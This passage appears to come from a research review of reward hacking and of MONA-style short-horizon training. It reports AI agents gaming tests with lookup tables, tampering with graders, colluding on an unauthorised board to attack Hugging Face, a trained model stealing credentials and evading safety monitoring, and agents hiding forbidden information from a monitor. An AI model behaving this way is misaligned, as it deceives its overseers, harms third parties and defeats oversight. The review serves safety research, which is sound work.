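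Catching the cheats would not be enough to train the habit away. In outcome training, a failed cheat gets a negative advantage only if another attempt in its group does better. None of the 13 combinations solved as many as 30% of the tasks, so many groups would contain no successes. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so training discourages the cheat no more than it discourages an honest attempt that failed.

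*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a less obvious failure. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to a whole operating system. Agents could see tests of each required feature by itself, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. The paper measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

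Most of this gap did not come from deliberate cheating. On a database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts didn't work together. That looks more like poor engineering than cheating, and weaker models did it more often. Showing the agents some tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9. But on a C compiler task, better test coverage widened the gap by 25 points.

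The compiler task also produced the clearest exploit. An agent ran the visible test programs through a compiler that was already on the machine and stored the results in a table. Its own 2,900-line "compiler" just looked up the answers in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

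That experiment involved no training, but GRPO would favor the same attempt. In a group of just these two attempts, with the visible tests as the reward, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The lookup table gets +1 and the real compiler gets −1, so training would make every line of the real compiler less likely.

It is unclear whether better models cheat more. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Rogero's review also covers reports from Cursor and from another benchmark, ImpossibleBench. Both reports found that stronger models generally cheat more, but each found a different developer's models to be an exception. The findings may differ partly because the studies count different things, since more skilled models produce fewer badly assembled programs but are also capable of elaborate exploits.

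### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also behaves badly in other ways, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues). The researchers told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents in its training data, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the hacks worked. According to Rogero, learning to cheat sharply increased other bad behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Outsiders couldn't tell how far the result depended on Anthropic's private training environments, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats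 the experiment outside the company and reports some of the same effect.

A serious case outside the laboratory occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work for METR at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often explained the attack as a way to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with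 it.

The following month, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tested whether flawed training environments could produce such behaviour. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus at large scale on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew to be hackable. They then put the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, into simulations of recent incidents. In one modelled on the Hugging Face attack, it stole credentials, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to take over the grader. In another, it attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

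The misbehaviour appeared mostly where the model could detect a grader. Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved in tests that had no clear grader, or no harmful action that would raise its score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, or that it cared about reward beyond the current episode. But this offers developers little reassurance, because a grader can appear in almost any setting. To satisfy a grader, the model gave advice on building biological weapons, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Because it behaved well elsewhere, ordinary alignment tests also gave little warning.

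OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards. According to OpenAI, partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Hacker-Opus may therefore be an extreme version of what ordinary training already produces, although the laboratories have remedies that reduce cheating in some newer models.

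### Whether the horizon is to blame

These results are strong evidence that outcome training can teach agents to cheat, but they don't show that a long optimisation horizon is the cause. Showing that would require training the same agent on the same tasks with the same checks, and changing only the horizon, k. None of the studies above did this, though a few smaller experiments with approval training have.

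SWE-Marathon and SpecBench compare finished products whose developers used different data, checks and amounts of training, most of which they don't disclose. A difference between two models could come from any of these. In both benchmarks, a "long-horizon" task is one that takes a long time or a lot of code. A long task gives an agent more chances to cheat, whatever the value of k in its training, and is also harder to do honestly.

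Some studies do partly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. On a benchmark by Thaman, which Zhao and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In an experiment Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 beliefs about what its users and its grader wanted. When those wishes conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training progressed. Hacker-Opus also changed after training on hackable tasks. But reinforcement learning adds both a longer horizon and a reward the model can exploit, and a model with k = 1 has such a reward too.

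Reward hacking can happen without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which models learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the models learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident also leaves the cause open. It covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, mostly over a single week. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, which makes it plausible that training rewarded the habit. METR has since called for investigations into whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Rewarding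 each agent only for its own result doesn't explain why some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others.

The cases also differ in how much a shorter horizon could have helped. Once an agent has the expected outputs, writing a lookup table is a single-step hack, and training with k = 1 would strengthen it too if the test results were the reward for that step. Some of the ExploitGym agents used a multi-step hack. They replaced the program they were meant to break into with a weaker version, then tried to crash the original so that the weaker one would load on restart. With k = 1, the replacement would get no credit for a later success, unless the overseer also approved of it.

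## Setting the horizon between imitation and outcomes

A designer can set the training horizon, k, anywhere from one step to the whole episode. With k = 5, for example, the agent learns from what happens over the next five steps and relies on someone's forecast for everything after that. A longer horizon gives more weight to measured rewards and less to the forecast, so it helps when the rewards are more reliable than the forecast.

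### One objective for every horizon

At each step, the agent looks for the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \hat{V}(s_{t+k})$$

The first k terms are rewards that the agent collects itself. The last term, V̂, is a forecast of all the reward still to come from the state the agent reaches after k steps. The forecast may come from a demonstrator, an overseer or a network trained on past episodes. In MONA, the overseer's approval serves as the forecast.

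With k = 1, the agent considers only its immediate reward and a forecast of the value of the next state. When k covers the rest of the episode, the agent needs no forecast and maximises the same return as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With k = 0, only V̂(s_t) remains, which can't help the agent choose because it forecasts the value of the current state and so is the same for every action. Imitation instead has the agent copy the demonstrator's action.

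Designers can also use this objective after training, while the agent is acting. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, trained an agent by imitation and kept the reward function and value function inferred during training. Before each move, the agent draws several candidate actions from its policy and simulates each one for a fixed number of steps. It then adds the inferred rewards to the value function's forecast and takes the candidate with the highest total. On three simulated movement tasks, this beat the closest competing method by 15.7% on average, and by 52.1% when the test conditions differed from the training conditions. The best horizons were 10 to 50 steps. If a designer trains an agent with a short horizon for safety, adding a planner like this later lengthens the horizon again.

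### One step better than the demonstrator

Suppose the forecast is the demonstrator's value function V_π, which is the reward the demonstrator would go on to earn from each state. With k = 1, the agent then picks the action with the highest

$$Q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, a) + \gamma V_\pi(s')\right]$$

where s′ is the next state. This is the expected return if the agent takes action a and the demonstrator finishes the episode. The demonstrator's own action is one of the options, so the best option is at least as good. At the next state the agent chooses in the same way, and again does at least as well as handing over to the demonstrator. Repeating this to the end of the episode shows that the agent's whole policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

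Textbooks call this a policy improvement step. Farquhar and colleagues use it to prove that MONA, given such a forecast, earns at least the demonstrator's expected return from every state. They also prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the forecast is the value function of an optimal policy. The agent then only has to look one step ahead, because the forecast already accounts for the later steps. Both results assume perfect training and concern measured reward.

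*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) turned the same idea into a training method called AggreVaTe. In each episode, the current agent acts until a randomly chosen step and tries one action. The demonstrator then takes over and finishes the task. The designer records the cost from that action onwards as a training example and adds it to the examples from earlier rounds, as in DAgger. The agent learns to choose the actions with the lowest cost.

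DAgger treats every disagreement with the demonstrator as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a car learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. An agent trained only to agree with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately. AggreVaTe's training data include the penalty for the fall.

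After enough rounds, the agent loses at most T × ε more points than the demonstrator, where ε is now the average number of points lost per step through mistakes that the best available policy still makes. If an episode has 100 steps and the agent makes a two-point mistake on 1% of them, ε is 0.02 and the agent finishes at most two points behind. DAgger's bound gives the same result when every mistake loses two points, but it counts every mistake as if it were the worst one, so AggreVaTe's bound is tighter when most mistakes are minor.

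The forecast assumes that the demonstrator will take over, but in use the agent has to carry on alone. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver with two routes to a destination, a short narrow road between cliffs and a longer safe one. Only the demonstrator can drive the narrow road without falling. The forecast favors that road because the demonstrator would get through quickly, so the agent takes it and eventually falls. A longer horizon can correct this because the agent itself drives for the first k steps, and a fall within those steps counts against the narrow road.

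### How a longer horizon makes up for a poor forecast

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, made the horizon the link between imitation and reinforcement learning. In their scheme, k = 1 gives AggreVaTe and an infinite k gives ordinary reinforcement learning. They asked how much an agent can lose if its forecast differs from the value of the best possible policy by up to e. Their proof gives

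$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\, e$$

When the agent plans k steps ahead, the forecast can be e too high for the chosen plan and e too low for the best plan. The forecast applies k steps from now, so its errors are multiplied by γ^k, and the agent loses at most 2γ^k e. It can lose the same amount over the next k steps, discounted by a further γ^k, and so on. The sum 2γ^k e × (1 + γ^k + γ^{2k} + …) gives the bound. A longer horizon therefore reduces both the weight of the forecast and how often the agent relies on it.

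Sun and colleagues assume that a single policy is best over k steps from every state at once. Such a policy may not exist, because the best action with one step to go can differ from the best action with five to go. The bound still holds for an agent that completes each k-step plan before making another. If the agent instead takes one step of its plan and then plans again, it consults the forecast at every step, and the usual guarantee is the weaker 2γ^k e / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the figures are:

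| k | γ^k / (1 − γ^k) | Largest loss if the agent completes each plan | Largest loss if it plans again at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 18.0e | 18.0e |
| 5 | 1.44 | 2.9e | 11.8e |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.1e | 7.0e |

The bound can't be improved at k = 1. Sun and colleagues construct a problem in which the forecast is wrong by just over half a point in every state, which is enough to rank the bad action above the good one each time. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 points, while a perfect agent would lose none.

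The error e is the distance from the best possible policy. A demonstrator who predicts her own results perfectly can still have a large e if she isn't very good at the task.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated control tasks, repeating each run with 25 random seeds. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its behavior and trained a value function on the recordings. They then used only the value function as a forecast, without consulting the expert again. On the four tasks with continuous controls, such as making a one-legged figure hop, agents needed a horizon k of about 20–30% of the episode to do well, and they learned very little with k = 1. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to swing itself upright and gets no reward until it succeeds, longer horizons did much better than k = 1. In 200-step episodes of Acrobot, horizons of 50 and 100 also clearly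 beat ordinary reinforcement learning. In another task, Mountain Car, k = 1 did well on average.

Shorter horizons also made results more consistent from run to run, because each action's credit depended on fewer later rewards and varied less by chance. So even when the reward is right, the longest horizon isn't always best for limited training.

### When the measured reward is wrong

Sun and colleagues assume the reward is correct in both their theory and their experiments. Under that assumption, a short horizon can only reduce performance, but when the reward is faulty, it can also protect against the fault.

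Suppose an agent has three steps to make a website faster, and a monitoring program scores the result. The first step commits the agent to one of four routes. After each step, an experienced engineer looks at the work and forecasts how much improvement is still to come. Later rewards are not discounted.

| Route | Measured rewards | True value | Forecast after one step | Forecast after two steps |
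|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: compress the images | 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Better: also store copies near the users | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar: reorganise the database | 0, 0, 15 | 15 | 2 | 14 |
| Tampering: alter the monitoring program | −1, 0, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one step, the half-reorganised database looks like a mess, so the engineer forecasts only 2. After another step, she can see where the reorganisation is going. She doesn't see how altering the monitoring program would make the site faster, so she forecasts 0 for it after one step and after two, even if she doesn't recognise it as tampering.

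The agent's score for each route is the sum of the first k rewards plus the forecast at that point:

| k | Usual | Better | Unfamiliar | Tampering | Agent's choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no scores | no scores | no scores | no scores | Usual, copied from the engineer | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 | −1 | Better | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | −1 | Unfamiliar | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 19 | Tampering | 0 |

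As the horizon k grows from 0 to 3, the measured return rises from 6 to 10, 15 and 19. The true value also rises at first, but then falls to zero.

Judged by measured reward, the engineer's worst forecast after one step is her 0 for tampering, which is about to earn 20. Her forecast of 2 for the database is off by only 13. A longer horizon replaces both forecasts with the measured results. That is an improvement for the database but a disaster for tampering, and the agent can't distinguish the two cases.

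Setting k = 2 works in this example because the engineer recognises the good route before the tampering earns its reward, but that order isn't guaranteed. If the tampering route earned −1, 20, 0, an agent with k = 2 would score it at 19 and choose it over the database, which scores 14. Even with the original rewards, k = 2 would lead to tampering if the engineer forecast more than 15 for that route after two steps, perhaps because the agent had given her a persuasive explanation.

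Now suppose she waits for the monitoring program's final reading and uses it as her forecast. After one step, the forecasts for the four routes become 6, 10, 15 and 20. With k = 1, the agent scores tampering at 19 and chooses it. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in an experiment where approval depended on outcomes.

AggreVaTe can also have this problem, even with k = 1, if it gets its forecasts by having the demonstrator finish the task and recording the result. Once the agent has altered the monitoring program, even an honest engineer who finishes the job will get a reading of 20. AggreVaTe was meant for tasks with a known cost function, where this way of forecasting does no harm.

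### A cut-off or a discount

Lowering the discount factor is another way to make an agent more short-sighted. Sun and colleagues note that Andrew Ng's 2003 dissertation had a result close to theirs, that a good forecast lets a designer lower the discount factor without losing much performance. But when the reward is faulty, a discount and a cut-off can have very different effects.

Suppose the agent in the website example trains on all three rewards, with a discount factor γ and no forecast. Reorganising the database is worth 15γ² and tampering is worth 20γ² − 1, so the agent tampers whenever γ is above about 0.45. At γ = 0.5, tampering is worth 4 and reorganising the database 3.75, so the agent tampers. At γ = 0.4, tampering is worth 2.2 and reorganising the database 2.4, so the agent reorganises the database.

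The lower discount factor works here only because the agent loses a point at the start if it tampers. Without that loss, tampering would score higher than the database at every γ above zero, because the discount shrinks 15 and 20 by the same proportion. A low discount factor also discourages work whose reward comes later. At γ = 0.4, the agent prefers 2.5 points now to 15 points two steps later.

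When k is greater than 1, rewards beyond the cut-off can still indirectly affect how an action is trained. With k = 2, the reward from the second step helps train the first action, but the reward from the third step doesn't. The third step's reward does help train the second action, however. This can change what the agent does at the second step and the reward it gets there, which counts towards the first action. For example, an agent may learn to exploit an altered monitoring program whenever it comes across one. If the exploit starts to bring reward at the second step, training also reinforces the first action, in which the agent altered the program.

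Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict, though probably milder than the effect of training on the full horizon. It doesn't arise with k = 1, because no later action affects the reward that counts. Training with k = 2 therefore differs in kind from training with k = 1, as well as looking one step further ahead.

### The horizon in MONA's gridworld

The most direct evidence on intermediate horizons comes from a small gridworld that Farquhar and colleagues built. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and then push two into the hole. They computed the agent's policy by value iteration, which works backwards from the horizon to find the best action in every state. This let them set the horizon exactly, from one step to the full 50.

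They took the forecast from a policy that does the task as intended, and added varying amounts of random noise to it to imitate a less reliable overseer. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. When the forecast was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which fits Sun and colleagues' bound. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent did well and didn't cheat.

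With no forecast at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided cheating better than it did with a very noisy forecast. Bad approval can therefore be worse for safety than no approval. One likely reason is that noise makes some useless moves look valuable, and a few of those lead towards the camera.

In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to cheating. Making the grid larger didn't change the overall pattern, because both the honest task and the cheat then took more steps. Ideally, k would be just below the length of the shortest hack, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will know that length in practice, so the designer has to guess low.

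These results come from a toy gridworld in which a computer can work out the best policy exactly. The language-model tasks in the same paper had only two steps, so there was no horizon to test between k = 1 and the full episode. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the gridworld with agents that learn by trial and error, and tested horizons of one and four steps with several sources of approval. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Agents with learned approval didn't return to heavy cheating, but they also mostly failed at the task, so the runs provide little evidence about the effect of the horizon. Heath leaves longer horizons to future work.

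Neither capability nor risk has to rise steadily with k. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step problem in which an agent with k = 1 earns 91 and an agent with k = 2 earns −91. For example, one path could bring rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other −1, 10 and −100. With k = 1, the agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the good path by luck. With k = 2, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the bad one. It chooses the good path for the right reason only with k = 3. If training is perfect, the full horizon always gives the highest measured return, but a partial increase in k can lower the return.

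Lengthening the horizon can also reduce risk before increasing it. Suppose altering the monitoring program in the website example earned 12 points immediately instead of losing one. With k = 1, the agent would score tampering at 12 and the better route at 9, so it would tamper. With k = 2, tampering would still score 12, but the database would score 14, so the agent would do honest work. With k = 3, tampering would score 32, and the agent would tamper again.

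Farquhar and colleagues describe this as finding a hack "by accident", because the set-up happens to bring reward within the horizon. They consider it much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, since few real actions both bring a quick reward and prepare a long deception. Even so, a designer who has tested k = 1 and k = 10 can't assume that an agent with k = 5 will behave somewhere in between.

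## Training on approval one step at a time

When a task requires planning ahead, an agent with a one-step horizon gets nearly all of its foresight from the overseer. Paul Christiano proposed such an agent in 2014, about ten years before MONA.

### Doing what the overseer would rate highest

In *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh doesn't actually have to rate every action, Arthur can base its estimate on a Hugh who has hours to spend on each decision, along with powerful computers and a team of assistants.

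An imitator would do what Hugh does. Arthur can do better, because Hugh may recognise a good idea that he would never have had. But Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, an agent trying to win would play the strongest move it could find, while Arthur would play the move that Hugh thinks is strongest. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore. Hugh could judge each of these well, and the resulting player might be much stronger than he is.

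The ratings must also account for risk. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can avoid this by marking needless caution down only slightly. If he rates the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it isn't, its expected rating is just above 0.995, so Arthur takes it.

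Christiano's main argument for safety is that mistakes in setting up such an agent would usually be mild. If Hugh rates Arthur's actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh soon notices. Giving an agent a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, may create a system that works against its users and has a reason to hide the problem from them.

### Why a rough idea of the overseer might be enough

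Christiano later extended this argument to a wider class he called act-based agents. In an essay on Arbital, he includes in this class approval-directed agents, imitators, and agents that learn what their user would prefer them to do in the short term. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to work out that its user would not approve of being killed. Killing the user is also not something the user would do, and it wouldn't serve any of the user's immediate purposes.

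He pictures the correct interpretation of what people want as the centre of a large crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will do things like ask the user what to do and not manipulate the answer, so the user can correct its remaining errors. The designer therefore only has to get human values close enough to right at the start for the agent to accept correction.

According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to predict people might infer that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility. If its notion of utility differed slightly from theirs, it could kill its users because that action scored highest. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, so they disagree about how easily a machine could detect the error. Ryan Carey argued that actions close to what people normally do may well be safe, but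 that an agent searching for the highest-scoring action can end up choosing one very unlike them.

Carey's objection applies more strongly to approval than to imitation, because an approval-directed agent looks for whatever Hugh would rate highest, which may be something he rates highly by mistake. Christiano accepts this and suggests having Hugh's approval guide the agent's internal reasoning too, so that it never looks for errors in his ratings. Christiano thought the most important question to follow up was probably whether anyone can build a capable agent without goal-directed reasoning inside it.

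He also identified a drawback of all act-based agents: they have only as much foresight as the user. The user could take days to evaluate a decision that the agent made in seconds, but must eventually be able to understand it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training procedure. The designer divides the task into steps and lets the agent run whole episodes as usual. Each step then gets two scores. The instantaneous reward, r^I, is what the environment pays for that step, and is often zero until the task is finished. The approval, r^A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the agent's prospects. The designer cuts each recorded episode into separate one-step episodes, adds the two scores for each step, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update on the result. Training therefore looks for the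 policy

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \right]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning would also count the expected rewards from every later step. Leaving them out takes only a small software change, and most of the effort goes into obtaining the approval.

David Lindner gave Filan the example of a developer who trains a research agent by letting it work for an hour and then judging whether its approach to the problem is good. With outcome training, the developer would instead let it work for a day and grade the final result.

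In the gridworld, the agent can block a camera and then push two boxes into the hole instead of one. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The overseer doesn't have to recognise a hack, because approval for a move is the reward that a well-behaved policy would go on to earn from the resulting position.

Suppose the agent can finish honestly in four moves. The right first move leaves the well-behaved policy three moves from finishing, so the approval is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, and subtracting 0.01 for the move itself gives a total score of 0.96. A move towards blocking the camera might leave that policy six moves from finishing, for an approval of 0.94 and a total of 0.93. MONA favours the honest move because the other only adds steps for the well-behaved policy. If the full hack takes 12 moves, it returns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, compared with 0.96 for honest work, so ordinary reinforcement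 learning favours blocking the camera.

### What the agent still has an incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues express this difference as a theorem about a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's action, for each state and for each reward. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. Utility nodes are the rewards that training uses to score the action. Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that the agent has an incentive to control something if and only if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a utility node.

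Let s_i stand for the state that action a_i produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility node, so for each later step j there is a path

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present step to the end of the episode. With MONA, only two paths lead from the action to a utility node:

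$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r_i^I \qquad\qquad a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r_i^A$$

The action still affects later states, but nothing that happens in those states affects the action's score. By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward.

The incentive to control the approval is a weakness, because an agent can gain by making its action look better to the overseer than it is, for example by attaching a persuasive but misleading explanation. It has no incentive, though, to make the overseer easier to fool at the next step. Christiano argues that an agent acting on a prediction of Hugh's ratings, as in one version of his proposal, would make no effort to manipulate them. MONA trains on ratings that the overseer actually gives, so an output that misleads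 the overseer can get a higher rating.

The result depends on the diagram being accurate. If the overseer waits to see what happens next before approving a step, the diagram gains an arrow from the later state to the approval, which restores the incentive to control that state. The theorem is about what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained agent does. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model could pursue a multi-step hack for reasons unrelated to this stage of its training.

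### The coding experiment

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, and had two steps per episode. On those two tasks, the methods used the same rewards and differed only in the horizon.

In the coding task, the agent writes ten tests and then code to pass them. The task used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. At first the agents made simple errors, such as returning the larger of two numbers when they should have returned the smaller. After 300 to 400 updates, both methods had improved the code, but the two agents' tests had already begun to differ. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested sentences,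 single letters and a string containing just a space.

By about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that call reduced the ordinary agent's length penalty by 0.016 points, at 0.002 points per character. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to code that always returned the same value.

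Both kinds of agent had tried strategies that involved the hack, so MONA's better results on the held-out tests weren't just due to its agents never coming across it.

It is less clear why the MONA agents wrote good tests. Ten copies of one correct test would have satisfied the rater's instructions. Lindner told Filan that the rater probably also had a slight preference for more thorough tests, which was probably the main reason the trick didn't appear under MONA. The team never ran the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. Lindner expects that MONA would still have avoided the trick, because the model doesn't tend to write trivial tests at the start and nothing would push it towards them. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write.

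Lindner argues that the rater's preference makes the experiment more realistic, because a person with only a rough understanding of the task would also find ten identical tests odd. That seems reasonable, and the ordinary agents cheated despite having the same rater. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when the overseer lacks this preference or prefers the wrong thing.

The agents started from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already good at problems like these. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways. The difference in safety doesn't depend on the prompt, since ordinary training still led to the hack without it and MONA didn't. But without the prompt, the MONA agent learned nothing new.

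### The loan experiment

In the second task, the agent reads a loan application and writes a summary of the relevant facts. It then accepts or rejects the loan using only that summary. The designers didn't want nationality to influence the decision, so a separate language model penalises any reference or allusion to nationality in the summary.

They built the data so that an agent could score higher by breaking this rule. For each invented applicant, they set the correct answer to "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed a random 30% of the answers and made every applicant whose answer was now "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. Income and expenses therefore predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could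 average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1.

Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agents scored more than any agent could without knowing the applicant's nationality. Yet the monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both methods. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct answer the same, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores barely moved. This confirmed that the ordinary agents' summaries had passed on the forbidden information without the monitor noticing.

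A developer who looked only at the measured reward and the monitor's reports would have been misled into concluding that the ordinary agents made better decisions and followed the rules just as well.

In a later version of the paper, Farquhar and colleagues reported that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's reward in one experiment, so that the agent gained points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still passed nationality on without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. So the pressure to hide nationality from the monitor probably didn't cause the concealment, and a developer can't assume that a model will reason openly just because nobody penalises it for doing so.

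They also tested whether the trick needed two coordinated steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model, which then made the decisions. Early in training, the copy did about as well as the agent, so the trick lay almost entirely in the summary. Later the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to write summaries that it could interpret better than the copy could. In both periods, the reward for the summary came one step later, and MONA doesn't pass that reward back to the summary step.

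However, MONA did nothing to stop the second step from using nationality. The agent still earned more for a correct decision, so it would benefit from any trace of nationality accidentally left in the summary. Lindner told Filan that with stronger training, the agent might have learned to pick up on such traces. Nationality had only two values in this task, which makes an accidental leak more likely than with more complicated information.

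The task was also easy for MONA because the applications contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summaries could be any length. The agent usually repeated most of the facts, even though nothing rewarded it for writing a useful summary. Lindner expects performance to drop with long applications and short summaries. The obvious remedy would be to have the overseer also rate whether a summary includes everything relevant.

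### The gridworld experiment

The gridworld was four squares by four. Its true reward, which the agent never saw, was +1 for the first box and -1 for any further box.

Besides calculating the best policy exactly, Farquhar and colleagues trained small neural networks with PPO, ten times with each method. Heath took the final results from the data they released:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
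|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These figures come from the original runs, so they aren't an independent replication. The overseer was also close to ideal, because its approval came from a policy the researchers computed from the true reward. Lindner described this to Filan as cheating, since a designer who had such a policy could simply copy it. As Heath describes the runs, the ordinary agents learned from the environment's reward while the MONA agents also had approval, so the two groups differed in feedback as well as horizon. The horizon sweep in the same gridworld is a cleaner test of the horizon's effect, because it varied the horizon and kept the source of approval the same.

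MONA encourages good early moves, so its agents in all these experiments might have avoided hacks only because they seldom got far enough to discover them. In early versions of the coding task, the language model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods produced well-behaved agents. Farquhar and colleagues therefore started MONA training in the gridworld with an agent that always cheated. It stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as an agent that started from scratch. Three runs gave similar results. MONA can evidently remove a habit the agent already has, at least when the approval is this good.

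In Heath's own short runs, where simple trained models supplied the approval, the best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so this is weak evidence about whether MONA is safe with a learned overseer. Heath didn't repeat the coding or loan experiments.

### The auction experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a task in which two agents could collude against the seller in a series of auctions. In each auction, the item had a certain value to each agent, and the winner earned the difference between that value and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher value in exactly half of the auctions. In some versions, the agents could exchange messages.

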